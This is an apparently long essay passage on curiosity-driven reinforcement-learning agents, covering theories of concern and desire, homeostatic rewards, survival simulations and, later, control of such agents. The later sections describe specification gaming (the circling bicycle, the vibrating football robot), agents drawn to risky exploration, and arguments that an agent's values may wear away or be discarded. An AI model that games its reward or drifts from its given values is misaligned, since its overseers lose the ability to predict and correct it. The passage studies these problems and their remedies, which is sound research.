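A system may have a goal in this sense without having a concern. DQN can fail to reach its goal, but a heart can also fail to pump blood without the failure mattering to the heart. Butlin gives a good reason to think the goal belongs to the whole system, but doesn't try to show that success matters to it. The 2022 paper is about the most basic form of agency, and it sets biological theories aside without arguing against them.

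### Desire without life

The reward theory of desire comes closer to describing something an agent cares about. Haas explains the theory in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in 2004 and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. On their theory, wanting something for its own sake means representing it, in perception or thought, in a way that makes it a reward. If a woman wants her father to be happy, her brain's reward system treats his happiness as a reward, and a stronger desire comes with a stronger reward signal.

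A simpler theory is that wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. This theory has trouble explaining desires about the past. The woman may want her late grandmother to have enjoyed her wedding, but she can't bring that about now. The reward theory can explain this desire because she can still represent the wedding as happy.

The definition doesn't include life or precariousness, so it can easily account for desires that have nothing to do with survival, such as wanting a team to win. Under this definition, the woman who can't be killed could still want her daughter to do well.

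It is less clear that a program could have desires. Schroeder and Arpaly compare their claim with the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition wouldn't be water. By the same reasoning, a program that worked like the brain's reward system might not have desires, because it wouldn't be the right kind of reward system. A program could have desires only if a reward system is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of.

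If a program can want things at all, an agent that gets reward for picking up keys would want keys, provided it represented them. It is harder to say what a curious agent would want. Its reward for a room fades with repeated visits, so perhaps it wants each new room for a while and then stops. Or perhaps it has one lasting desire, to see something unfamiliar, in which case it would have to represent the room as unfamiliar. In random network distillation, the critic measures the gap between two lists of numbers, but the part of the agent that chooses its actions may represent only what the room looks like.

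Haas prefers a broader theory, in which an agent can want something because it is a reward or because it has expected value, meaning it is likely to lead to reward later. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but someone can want to grind them to have the coffee. In the same way, a curious agent could want a key it had seen a hundred times because it unlocks the door to an unfamiliar room.

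### Two players of the same game

Suppose two agents are playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, one rewarded for its score and the other for novelty. The table compares what each account implies about them.

| Account | What it requires | Player seeking novelty | Player seeking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froese and Ziemke | Producing itself under threat of ceasing to exist, and regulating its behaviour accordingly | No concern | No concern |
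| Guckelsberger and Salge | A precarious existence, maintained through empowerment | No concern | No concern |
| Butlin | Having learned to act for later reward | Has a goal | Has a goal |
| Reward theory of desire | Representing something in a way that makes it a reward | May want novelty | May want points |

No account treats the two players differently just because one computes its own reward. The accounts disagree about whether an agent needs a precarious existence, a certain history of learning or a certain kind of representation for anything to matter to it. The two players are alike in the first two respects and may be alike in the third.

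In the reward theory, whether anything matters to an agent depends on whether the agent represents something as a reward, however the reward arises. So the theory gives no more reason to think that things matter to the novelty seeker, which turns what it observes into reward as an animal does, than to the other player, which receives its points from the game.

Curious agents often learn to keep their characters from dying, but this doesn't show that they care about staying alive. The program is in no danger when its character dies. The agent avoids dying only because it would return to the start of the game, which is too familiar to be rewarding. If the start were different every time, dying might become rewarding.

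The case that both players have goals is fairly strong, because it rests on how they learned, which researchers can check. Whether either player has a concern depends on whether having one requires precariousness, and neither enactivists nor their opponents have settled that question.

### Concern and feeling

None of these accounts explains whether a curious agent feels anything. Froese and Ziemke sometimes conflate this question with whether anything matters to the agent, moving from the claim that robots don't care what they are doing to the suggestion that there is nothing it is like to be one. But they accept in a footnote that tracing concern to metabolism doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. Butlin does not treat emotion as essential to agency, and Haas says the mind assigns reward "subpersonally", meaning through processes that the person doesn't carry out herself.

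People can also want something while feeling nothing. A woman in a dreamless sleep, for example, still wants her father to be happy. But she has had feelings before and will wake up, so her case doesn't show that something could matter to a being that never felt anything. Anyone who thinks nothing could matter to such a being would first want to know whether the agent has experiences, and they couldn't learn that just from a description of how it computes its reward.

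## What changes when the agent has needs it must meet to keep running?

Most curiosity-driven agents keep running no matter what they do, because people supply the electricity and repair the computer. If enactivists are right that nothing matters to a system unless its existence depends on what it does, an obvious response is to give the agent needs it must meet to keep running. Researchers have done this in several ways, mostly in simulation.

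### Reward for getting back to normal

Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward for a learning agent. Each quantity has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is the distance from the set point, and the reward is how much an outcome reduces it:

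drive = |set point − present level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a piece of food is worth 3 units.

| Energy before eating | Energy after eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The same food earns +3 when the agent's energy is 4 but −1 when it is 9, because eating then takes the agent from 1 unit too low to 2 units too high. By the usual tests this reward is extrinsic, like hunger. But the agent can have too much energy, whereas a game score, novelty and empowerment have no level above which more is bad.

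Keramati and Gutkin's full formula covers several needs at once:

drive = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the needs, and n and m are exponents, with n greater than m and m greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance. The reward for the food is then 27 at an energy of 4 but only 15 at 6, so the food is worth more to a hungrier agent. If the agent is also 6 units short of water, the reward at an energy of 4 drops to about 14. Similarly, hunger can suppress sexual behaviour in animals, and a lack of calcium can reduce their appetite for phosphorus.

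An agent whose drive is the square of its shortfall will also prefer a steady food supply to an unreliable one that provides the same amount on average. A constant shortfall of 2 units gives a drive of 4, while alternating between no shortfall and a shortfall of 4 units gives an average drive of 8.

### Starving in order to eat

Such an agent gains nothing by starving itself so that it can earn reward by eating. Under the simple formula, it gets a reward of −3 when its energy falls from 10 to 7, and +3 when it eats enough to return to 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward counts for only 2.7, so the agent loses 0.3 overall.

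Discounting is essential here. Without it, every route from one energy level to another earns the same total, including a route that nearly kills the agent. Keramati and Gutkin proved that for any route ending at the set point,

discounted reward = initial drive − (1 − γ) × discounted drive

The discounted drive is the sum of the drives after each step, with later ones counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes straight from 4 to 10 earns 6, while one that drops to 1 first earns −3 + 0.9 × 9, or 5.1. Since the initial drive is fixed, the agent gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as it can. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

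The theory of homeostatic reward is a modern version of Clark Hull's, which held that animals act to reduce bodily deficits, and it fixes some of its faults. For example, Hull couldn't easily explain why animals act before they have a deficit. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward also learned to warm up when it saw the cue, because this kept it closer to its set point once the alcohol took effect.

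Keramati and Gutkin's theory doesn't explain curiosity. They say it applies only to rewards that the body has a system for regulating, and they leave novelty and social rewards for future work. A robot that needs both food and new experiences would still have to add two different rewards together.

### Taste and nourishment

An animal enjoys food long before digesting it, so the reward can't depend on the deficit having already shrunk. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much the food will reduce the deficit. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet it took the same total amount of water to satisfy them, whichever way it arrived.

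The estimate can be wrong. Animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. To model very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, adding T has the same effect as raising the set point by T divided by twice the food's energy value. For example, if the set point is 10, the food provides 3 units of energy and T is 12, the agent behaves as though its set point were 12, and it overeats.

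The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if the agent's estimates are right on average. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could collect plenty of reward while running out of power. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses neural networks to extend the approach to eating over longer periods.

### Keeping away from the brink

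An animal can't learn by trial and error that a lethal body temperature is bad, because reaching that temperature would kill it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move its internal state up or down by 1 at each step. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units away. It began by moving at random, so a long run in the wrong direction was unlikely, and each step away from the set point made it less inclined to take that step again. Among 100,000 such agents, each followed for 1,500 steps, the furthest any strayed was 61 units.

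This simulation shows how an agent could learn to avoid extremes it has never experienced, but the agents' task was easy. They could move back towards the set point at any time, whereas a starving animal keeps losing energy until it finds food. No state was lethal either, so an agent 61 units from the set point could still return.

### Three agents and one food supply

*Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) describes a simulation in which three agents shared a resource, such as food, that never exceeded 12 units. In each round, an agent could eat 2 units or wait. A satisfied agent that didn't eat became needy, and a needy agent that didn't eat died permanently, so each had to eat at least every other round.

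The agents received no reward for staying alive. They chose whichever action led to the highest empowerment over a fixed number of rounds, and a dead agent has zero empowerment because its actions have no effect. Each agent had a correct model of how eating worked but had to estimate how the others would behave. Some started with an estimate that the others would eat in every round, and some that they would eat about half the time. The agents slowly corrected these estimates during the game.

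Guckelsberger and Polani measured scarcity by comparing the food supply with the 48 units that three greedy agents would eat in eight rounds. Scarcity is 0 when there is enough for all three to be greedy, and 0.25 when there are only 36 units. When food was plentiful, the agents generally ate whenever they could. At a scarcity of 0.25, agents that expected the others to be frugal ate when the supply was high and saved food when it was low, although nobody had programmed them to save it.

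The experimenters ran 21,600 simulations at 27 levels of scarcity. Survival over all eight rounds fell sharply at a scarcity of 0.47, where the initial supply was too small for all three agents to survive, whatever they did. The agents' assumptions about one another made little difference by the end of a run, but halfway through, agents that expected frugal companions had survived much better at higher levels of scarcity. At 0.75, the supply started at 12 units and never grew, which is exactly enough for three agents to last four rounds by eating every other round. Agents that looked only one round ahead managed to do this.

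Looking further ahead sometimes made the agents worse at surviving. At the same scarcity, an agent that expected its companions to be greedy and looked six rounds ahead had an empowerment of zero in every situation. It predicted that it would end up dead whatever it did, so eating scored no higher than starving. Guckelsberger and Polani describe some of their agents as suicidal and suggest matching how far an agent looks ahead to how long it could survive.

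Empowerment counts only the difference an agent can still make at the end of its horizon, so it gives an agent that expects to be dead by then no reason to eat now. A homeostatic reward would still lead that agent to eat, because eating reduces its present hunger. Guckelsberger and Salge later cited this simulation as evidence that agents maximising empowerment can survive serious shortages. The agents did survive in some conditions, but their success depended on what they assumed about one another and how far they looked ahead.

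### Machines that depend on their own answers

In these simulations, the computer calculates the agent's next move equally well whether the agent is well fed or about to starve. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building vulnerable machines, which would have to look after their own condition to keep working.

They later tested a version of the idea with Hartmut Neven in *Need is All You Need* (2022), using "vulnerable" neural networks, whose classifications affect their own functioning. An ordinary network that misclassifies a picture may be corrected in training, but the object in the picture has no effect on it. In a vulnerable network, the classification itself can change how well the network works afterwards. The paper reports that such networks adapt to concept shift, a change in what the right answers are, as when a berry that used to be safe becomes poisonous.

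That would be a practical reason to build needs into a learning system. It is weaker evidence that the answers matter to the network, because the researchers still decided how each classification would affect the network.

In September 2026 Belikov proposed a similar experiment for agents that move around, as a way to get them out of traps like the dial with 1,024 settings. Low energy would make an agent's actions weaker and less reliable:

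actual action = m × chosen action + σ × random noise

As energy falls, m shrinks and σ grows. One suggestion is to set σ to −ln(energy / maximum energy), up to a limit. This gives 0 at full energy, about 0.7 at half and 2.3 at a tenth. Catching prey or finding food would restore energy but earn no reward. An agent that maximised empowerment should still learn to eat, because hunger would reduce its control.

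The proposed tests would give the agent a toy it can control, a noisy television and prey that tries to escape. Belikov would measure how much time the agent spends on toys and how low its energy gets before it starts chasing prey. An agent might chase prey simply because prey is interesting, so one comparison would switch off the effect of energy on movement and another would replace the prey with food that stays still.

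The result of the experiment could depend on the reward. An agent that seeks surprise might prefer to stay hungry, because hunger would make its own movements hard to predict. This would be a form of the noisy television problem, in which an agent keeps watching random noise because it can't predict it, except that the noise would come from the agent's own body.

### Is anything lost when the counter reaches zero?

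An enactivist could object that simulated energy is just another variable the designer chose. The designer decides how fast it falls, how much food restores and what happens at zero. Nothing is really lost at zero, either. Agents died in many of the 21,600 simulations, but this did not harm the computer, and the experimenters could bring the agents back by starting another run.

The usual reply is that a system's organisation matters, rather than its material. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but remains the same cell because its processes keep sustaining one another. If processes in a computer sustained one another in the same way, dismissing them for not being chemical would be arbitrary. Guckelsberger and Salge adopt a definition of self-maintenance that isn't limited to chemistry. They point out that Froese and Ziemke also don't want to limit the theory to carbon-based life, even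 though most of their examples are simulations of biochemistry.

Being able to restart a program doesn't show that it has nothing to lose. A frozen embryo can spend years with its chemistry almost stopped and then develop normally, but nobody draws that conclusion about living things.

The reply is a good argument against ruling out computers altogether, but it doesn't apply to the energy counter, because the counter lacks the right organisation. In the food simulation, the agent dies when its energy reaches zero only because the experimenters wrote that rule. An animal needs no such rule, because its cells stop working when they run out of fuel.

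Guckelsberger and Salge say that precarious conditions must either be specified by a designer or emerge from what the agent depends on. The energy counter clearly comes from a designer. Belikov's agent would depend more on its energy, since hunger would impair its actions, but it would keep some strength even at zero and could recover. The vulnerable networks come closer to the enactivists' requirement because their answers affect how they work, but they don't make or repair their own parts.

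One can imagine software that must maintain itself, such as a group of programs that repair one another on a computer that keeps corrupting its files. If one program stopped, the rest would soon fail, and without a backup the whole system would be lost. This system would have much more at stake than an agent with an energy counter. It is harder to say whether it would have a concern of its own. Guckelsberger and Salge report that Froese and Ziemke acknowledge there is not yet any way to test whether a non-biological system makes itself a distinct unit.

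### Habits that keep themselves going

Some enactivists think a robot could have something at stake without building its own body. Froese's design principles require a machine to physically produce itself, but Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) accept in *The Problem of Meaning* that such machines have proved difficult to make. They take up an alternative first suggested by Di Paolo, in which a pattern of behaviour sustains itself.

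Suppose a robot tends to circle a lamp. Circling keeps the light on its left sensor, and light on that sensor makes it turn left. Each circle strengthens the connection between the sensor and the turn, but the connection fades with disuse, so the habit survives only as long as the robot keeps practising it. Moving the lamp a little further away would be bad for the habit, even if it didn't affect the robot's battery.

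Kiverstein and colleagues use the term sensorimotor autonomy for a system of such patterns that keep one another going. They argue that it can give an agent values and goals, much as staying alive does for an organism. This would help explain why people care about so much besides survival. A pianist who injures her hand may be in no danger of dying, but she could lose a way of life built over thirty years of practice.

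The proposal also avoids part of the objection to energy counters, because the robot actually has the habit and can lose it, while the counter stands for food that doesn't exist. But a designer still decides how quickly unused connections fade, and an engineer with a copy of the robot's memory could restore the habit.

Sustaining itself can't be enough for things to matter to a system, either, because a candle flame sustains itself and nothing matters to it. Kiverstein and colleagues also require adaptivity, so the robot would have to act when its habit was at risk, for example by following the lamp.

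Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe this mathematically using active inference, the theory in which an agent chooses actions with a low expected free energy. But the underlying mathematics applies to almost anything. Two pendulums swinging in step can be described as inferring each other's positions, although neither can act to change its situation. The researchers therefore distinguish "mere" active inference from an adaptive kind, in which a system chooses actions for their expected results. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food.

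Other enactivists doubt that this will work. Some argue that an organism's history changes it permanently, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, while a system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of how it got there. Others argue that the mathematics applies only when agent and environment affect each other symmetrically, whereas a real agent is the more active of the two. Kiverstein and colleagues answer the first objection by suggesting models that never settle into one state for long, but acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built them yet.

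If habits give a robot something to lose, curiosity could weaken them. A robot rewarded for learning progress would stop getting reward from circling a lamp once it could predict what would happen, and the habit would fade. But a robot with only habits would have no reason to leave the lamp.

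## Do self-generated drives make agents harder to predict and direct?

A curiosity reward that draws a robot away from an old habit could also draw it away from its assigned task. People who worry about controlling such agents may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

- **The bonus changes which behaviour is best.** Even a perfectly trained agent would then neglect its task. Both experiments and proofs bear on this.
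- **Exploring does harm on the way.** The agent may cause damage before it learns to behave well. The support for this is an observation of agents playing games and a theorem with strong assumptions.
- **The agent's targets move as it learns.** Experiments show that this happens, but the case that it is dangerous rests on argument.

### When loitering pays

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left. It can use them to finish a task with a reward of 10, or it can loiter in front of a screen full of static, which gives it an intrinsic reward of 0.5 per step. It doesn't have time for both. Ignoring discounting, the total reward for loitering is 50 × β, where β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. With β at 0.1, loitering is worth 5, so the agent should do the task. With β at 0.2, the two are worth the same, and with any higher weight the agent should loiter.

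An agent that loiters at a β of 0.3 is maximising exactly the reward its designers gave it, so more training won't help. A bonus that fades with familiarity does. If the reward were divided by the square root of the number of steps, as in a count-based bonus, 100 steps of loitering would earn about 9.3 × β, and loitering would be the better strategy only if β were above about 1.08.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small world with a similar trap. The agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a spot at the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contained red dots, which moved to new random places at the start of each episode and so stayed novel. An agent with a bonus from random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, got distracted by the dots and scored less than an agent with no bonus.

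The same bonus had mixed effects in 61 Atari games, helping greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurting in *James Bond*. Overall, an agent with the bonus had a 49 per cent chance of outscoring one trained on the score alone.

An engineer could try to find a better β for each game, but Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a selection of games, and none helped consistently. Making the two rewards about equal in size improved the results in *James Bond* and worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*. *James Bond* is supposed to need little exploration, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

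### Fading the bonus

The simplest remedy is to gradually reduce the bonus's weight, β, to zero during training. If β falls steadily from 0.3 to 0, it passes 0.2 a third of the way through, and from then on completing the task yields more reward than loitering. By the end, only the extrinsic reward remains, so the best policy is the same as if there had never been a bonus.

The designer has to choose how quickly the bonus fades before knowing how long exploration will take. If the bonus disappears too soon, the agent may never find the task's reward, and if it lasts too long, the agent may not have time to unlearn the habit of lingering. A fading bonus did better overall than a constant one in the Atari games, but in a few of them, including *Carnival*, the agent seemed to need more exploration late in training.

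### A bonus the agent pays back

Another remedy keeps the bonus but makes it cancel out. It grew out of a problem with rewards for progress. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm simulated a bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards a goal. The bicycle learned to ride in small circles, because it earned reward each time it headed for the goal and lost none when it turned away.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds this reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

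shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 at the start and 5 near the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving from the start to near the goal earns 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 5, or −5, which is discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later. Riding in a circle therefore earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on every route. In the sum of all the shaping rewards, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the starting state is left:

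new value of action a in state s = old value − Φ(s)

The agent loses Φ(s) whichever action it takes, so the best action stays the same. This holds if the task goes on forever or stops in a fixed end state. If an episode can stop anywhere, the potential of the last state doesn't cancel, and the designer has to set it to zero.

Curiosity doesn't fit this formula easily, because the novelty of a room depends on the agent's history as well as on the room. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) proposed giving the intrinsic reward as usual and subtracting the total on the last step of the episode. The loitering agent would then gain no net intrinsic reward from its 100 steps in front of the static, so it would do better to complete the task, whatever the value of β. A variant subtracts each reward after a fixed delay. In two small test worlds,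 one with a locked door and one with a cliff, these methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up its learning.

The proof requires that the reward at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Rewards for novelty and prediction error meet this condition, but most empowerment bonuses don't, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Keeping the best policy unchanged doesn't help the agent find it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fading bonus and the methods that cancel bonuses with later penalties in *Montezuma's Revenge*. None did better than ordinary random network distillation, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Long episodes may be part of the reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a reward of 0.5 from 1,000 steps earlier takes a penalty of about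 11,600, which must be hard to learn from.

Their alternative changes the bonus only when the bonus would change which action ranks highest. Suppose action A leads to an extrinsic return of 10 and an intrinsic return of 1, while B leads to 8 and 5. B would have the higher total, 13 to 11, so the method cuts B's intrinsic return to just under 3. If B's intrinsic return had been 2, A would already have had the higher total, and the method would not have changed the bonus.

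This agent outperformed the one with the ordinary bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the proof uses the true value of each action, while a real agent has only estimates from its neural networks. Those estimates are least reliable early in training, when the agent has scored few points and most needs its curiosity.

### Making the score a constraint

Chen and colleagues turned the problem into one of constrained optimisation. Their agent should get as much total reward as possible, provided that it earns as much extrinsic reward as the best policy for the task would. Since nobody knows in advance how much that is, they train a second policy on extrinsic reward alone and compare the two. The curious policy then learns from

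reward = (1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

α goes up when the curious policy earns less extrinsic reward than the other policy, and goes down when it earns more, leaving more room for exploring. In the loitering example with β at 1, loitering is worth 50 and the task is worth 10 × (1 + α), so the agent returns to the task once α is above 4.

In the world with the red dots, α fell for the first half a million steps, while the agent was looking for the goal. It levelled off once the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. This agent did better than the distracted agent and the one without a bonus. Across the 61 Atari games, it had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring an agent trained only on the score, and a 59 per cent chance of outscoring one with a fading bonus.

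This improvement is useful but far from a guarantee, because the algorithm assumes that the two policies behave similarly, and the policy it uses for comparison may be poor. Preliminary tests that replaced random network distillation with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module gave less consistent gains.

More recent work varies the weight on the intrinsic bonus by state. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) trains a small network to raise the weight in states where the bonus tends to come before extrinsic reward, and to lower it elsewhere. The paper compares this method with five fixed weights in five small grid worlds. The best fixed weight differed from task to task, and overly large weights made learning unstable. The learned weight gave strong and steady results in four of the worlds without task-specific tuning.

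The fifth was a large empty room with a single goal. Most attempts there earned no extrinsic reward for the network to learn from, so the adjustable weight brought no clear gain. This limitation matters because tasks with very rare rewards are the main reason for adding curiosity.

All these remedies also require an extrinsic reward. They don't help with a robot rewarded only for varied movement, like the Ant that turned and jumped, because it has no specified task from which curiosity could distract it. If the extrinsic reward is badly chosen, the remedies will preserve the wrong behaviour.

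### Specified rewards go wrong too

The bicycle rode in circles because its designers had rewarded the wrong behavior, not because it was curious. Forbes and colleagues mention a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a racing agent that kept crashing into obstacles instead of completing the course.

It would be unfair to compare curious agents with an ideal agent that does what its designer intended. A specified reward can even cause loitering that a better reward function would prevent, as it did in Singh and colleagues' experiment with boxes.

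Curiosity may still cause more trouble, because what a curious agent finds rewarding depends on its surroundings and everything it has already learned, as well as on the formula. An engineer who sees the robot vibrating can see that the formula counts touches and change it to count goals. With a curious agent, the same formula may work well in one building and fail in another because somebody left a television on. The Atari results fit this, since one bonus helped in some games and hurt in others for reasons that were hard to predict.

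But those experiments measured scores, and a low-scoring agent can be very easy to predict if, for example, it always stays in front of the television. To test predictability directly, researchers could have engineers forecast what agents with each kind of reward will do, and then count how often the forecasts are right.

### Dancing with skulls

Keeping the best policy unchanged does nothing about the risks an agent takes while it is learning. The best-known example of risky exploration comes from the study of random network distillation. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often started playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that disappear. They called this "dancing with skulls", and they saw similar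 behaviour in *Pitfall!*

They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations still look new to the agent because these are hard to get into, so it has seen fewer of them than safe ones. The record of one game supports this, since four of the peaks they labelled in the agent's curiosity reward came when it lost a life and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

The agent's training may also have encouraged this behavior. Its return from novelty continued after game over, so it lost little by dying, and by then it also had few points left to lose. An agent whose rewards all ended at death would presumably be more careful.

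Burda and colleagues observed this behavior in some trained agents, but did not measure how often it happened or test their explanation. It would matter much more outside a game. A walking robot rewarded for novelty might be drawn to the edge of a staircase because it has spent so little time there, and a fall could damage the only body it has to learn with.

### Trying everything

A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) suggests that the danger is more general. It concerns agents with a very ambitious guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In the strong form, the agent's expected future reward eventually gets as close as you like to the best achievable from its current position. The guarantee must hold with probability 1 in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds that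 never restart.

They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there is "no heaven", meaning that the agent can't reach a situation where it gets nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, they prove that any event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. For example, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

The proof starts by showing that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a roof 10 times, been badly hurt each time, and decided never to jump again. Nothing it has seen rules out a world just like the real one except that the eleventh jump leads to maximum reward forever. In that world, an agent that never jumps again would permanently get less than the best possible reward, which would break its guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of jumps.

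If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. With unlimited attempts, that chance falls to zero, so the agent can survive indefinitely only if such opportunities stop coming up.

Cohen and colleagues call that second outcome "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital, where staff know that a patient can harm himself even with a pen. The word doesn't suit every agent, however, since a chess program isn't handicapped by having no move that would destroy it.

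A second version of the theorem covers agents that come close to the best reward only on average over time. These agents must also keep trying everything, but the conclusion is slightly weaker, because opportunities for destruction may still come up as long as they become rare enough.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does apply to some curious agents. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount of information, and this threshold gradually falls. Inq is more likely to explore the more information it expects to gain. Both have a version of the guarantee, so in a dangerous world both will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The same is true of an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which acts for a while as though one randomly chosen theory of the world were true. This agent gets no reward for curiosity, so the danger comes from the guarantee.

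The agents that explored *Super Mario Bros.* and *Montezuma's Revenge* had no such guarantee. They get stuck, stop exploring and leave things untried, so the theorem doesn't show that they are doomed. The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent could meet its conditions and work safely for a thousand years before trying the fatal action.

Some agents can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues explain its behaviour with a simpler agent that has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing at first, but might start giving a reward of 1 forever at some unknown time. The agent at first believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the second button will never give a reward.

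With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the second button once at the start is worth about 0.59 on Cohen and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent presses it at step 100 and still gets nothing. The chance that the button will ever produce a reward is now 1 in 103. Trying again is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops, and it might miss a very large reward as a result. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and he never tried it.

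This problem is easy to miss in games and laboratory tasks because they restart. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which would make every mistake reversible. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

One proposed agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it becomes more likely to let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its next actions. A proof shows that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and needs the mentor less and less. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and the existing agents with the ambitious guarantee.

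Mentee shows that an agent can use curiosity to decide when to ask for help. But the mentor must be trustworthy, and the agent in the proof considers every computable world, which no real computer can do. The guarantee is also more modest, since the agent is only assured of matching the mentor.

### Targets that move

Learning changes what a curious agent pursues even when its reward formula stays the same, as it did for the robot dog on the play mat. Suppose a household robot gets reward for learning progress. In March it is improving fastest at stacking plates, and its makers check that it does this safely. By June it has mastered stacking plates and is improving fastest at opening cupboards, including the one with the medicines. The March safety test was accurate, but it didn't cover opening cupboards.

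Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, make a broader version of this argument. They define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable for an observer:

- **Novel:** if the observer stops watching, there will always be a later product that she predicts worse than the earlier ones.
- **Learnable:** the longer she watches, the better she predicts any given later product.

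Suppose a researcher stops following such a system in January. Her average error in predicting its output might be 2 for February and 5 for June. If she had kept watching until May, her error for June might have been 3.

Sheth and colleagues conclude that such systems are necessarily unpredictable, and that this makes their safety hard to judge. For example, nobody could tell at the start whether a system that makes scientific discoveries would one day come up with the recipe for a dangerous virus. They also point out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is likely to do things its reward function scores highly, which gives people some idea of what to expect. An open-ended system has no explicit objective on which to base such predictions.

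The first part of the conclusion follows from the definition. But we may be able to predict whether a system will be safe even when we can't predict exactly what it will produce. For example, nobody can predict the next poem from a program that writes original poetry, but we can predict that the poem won't physically harm anyone. The learnability requirement also helps observers, because it means that people who keep watching the system will understand it better than those who test it once.

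Most curious agents are not open-ended in this sense. The agent that got stuck in *Super Mario Bros.* ran out of things to be curious about, and an agent rewarded for empowerment may settle in one place. Curious agents also have an explicit reward formula, although it is less useful for predicting their behavior than a game score would be.

The proposed safeguards include repeating safety tests as the system changes, and using a lightweight monitor to check everything and pass doubtful cases to people. Designers could also limit how complicated the system's products become, so that people can still understand them. Sheth and colleagues think a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty is unavoidable, which seems right if people have to check each new product before the system moves on. Their position paper includes no experiments to show how large the risks are or how well the safeguards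 work.

### Can the values change as well?

The household robot kept the same formula even as its targets changed. It would be more worrying if an agent lost the values it started with. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that any machine with general intelligence would need to motivate itself and keep learning throughout its life, and that its "factory settings" for good behaviour might wear away or be deliberately discarded. He thinks the most we can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which the agent almost always behaves acceptably to almost everyone, much like a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

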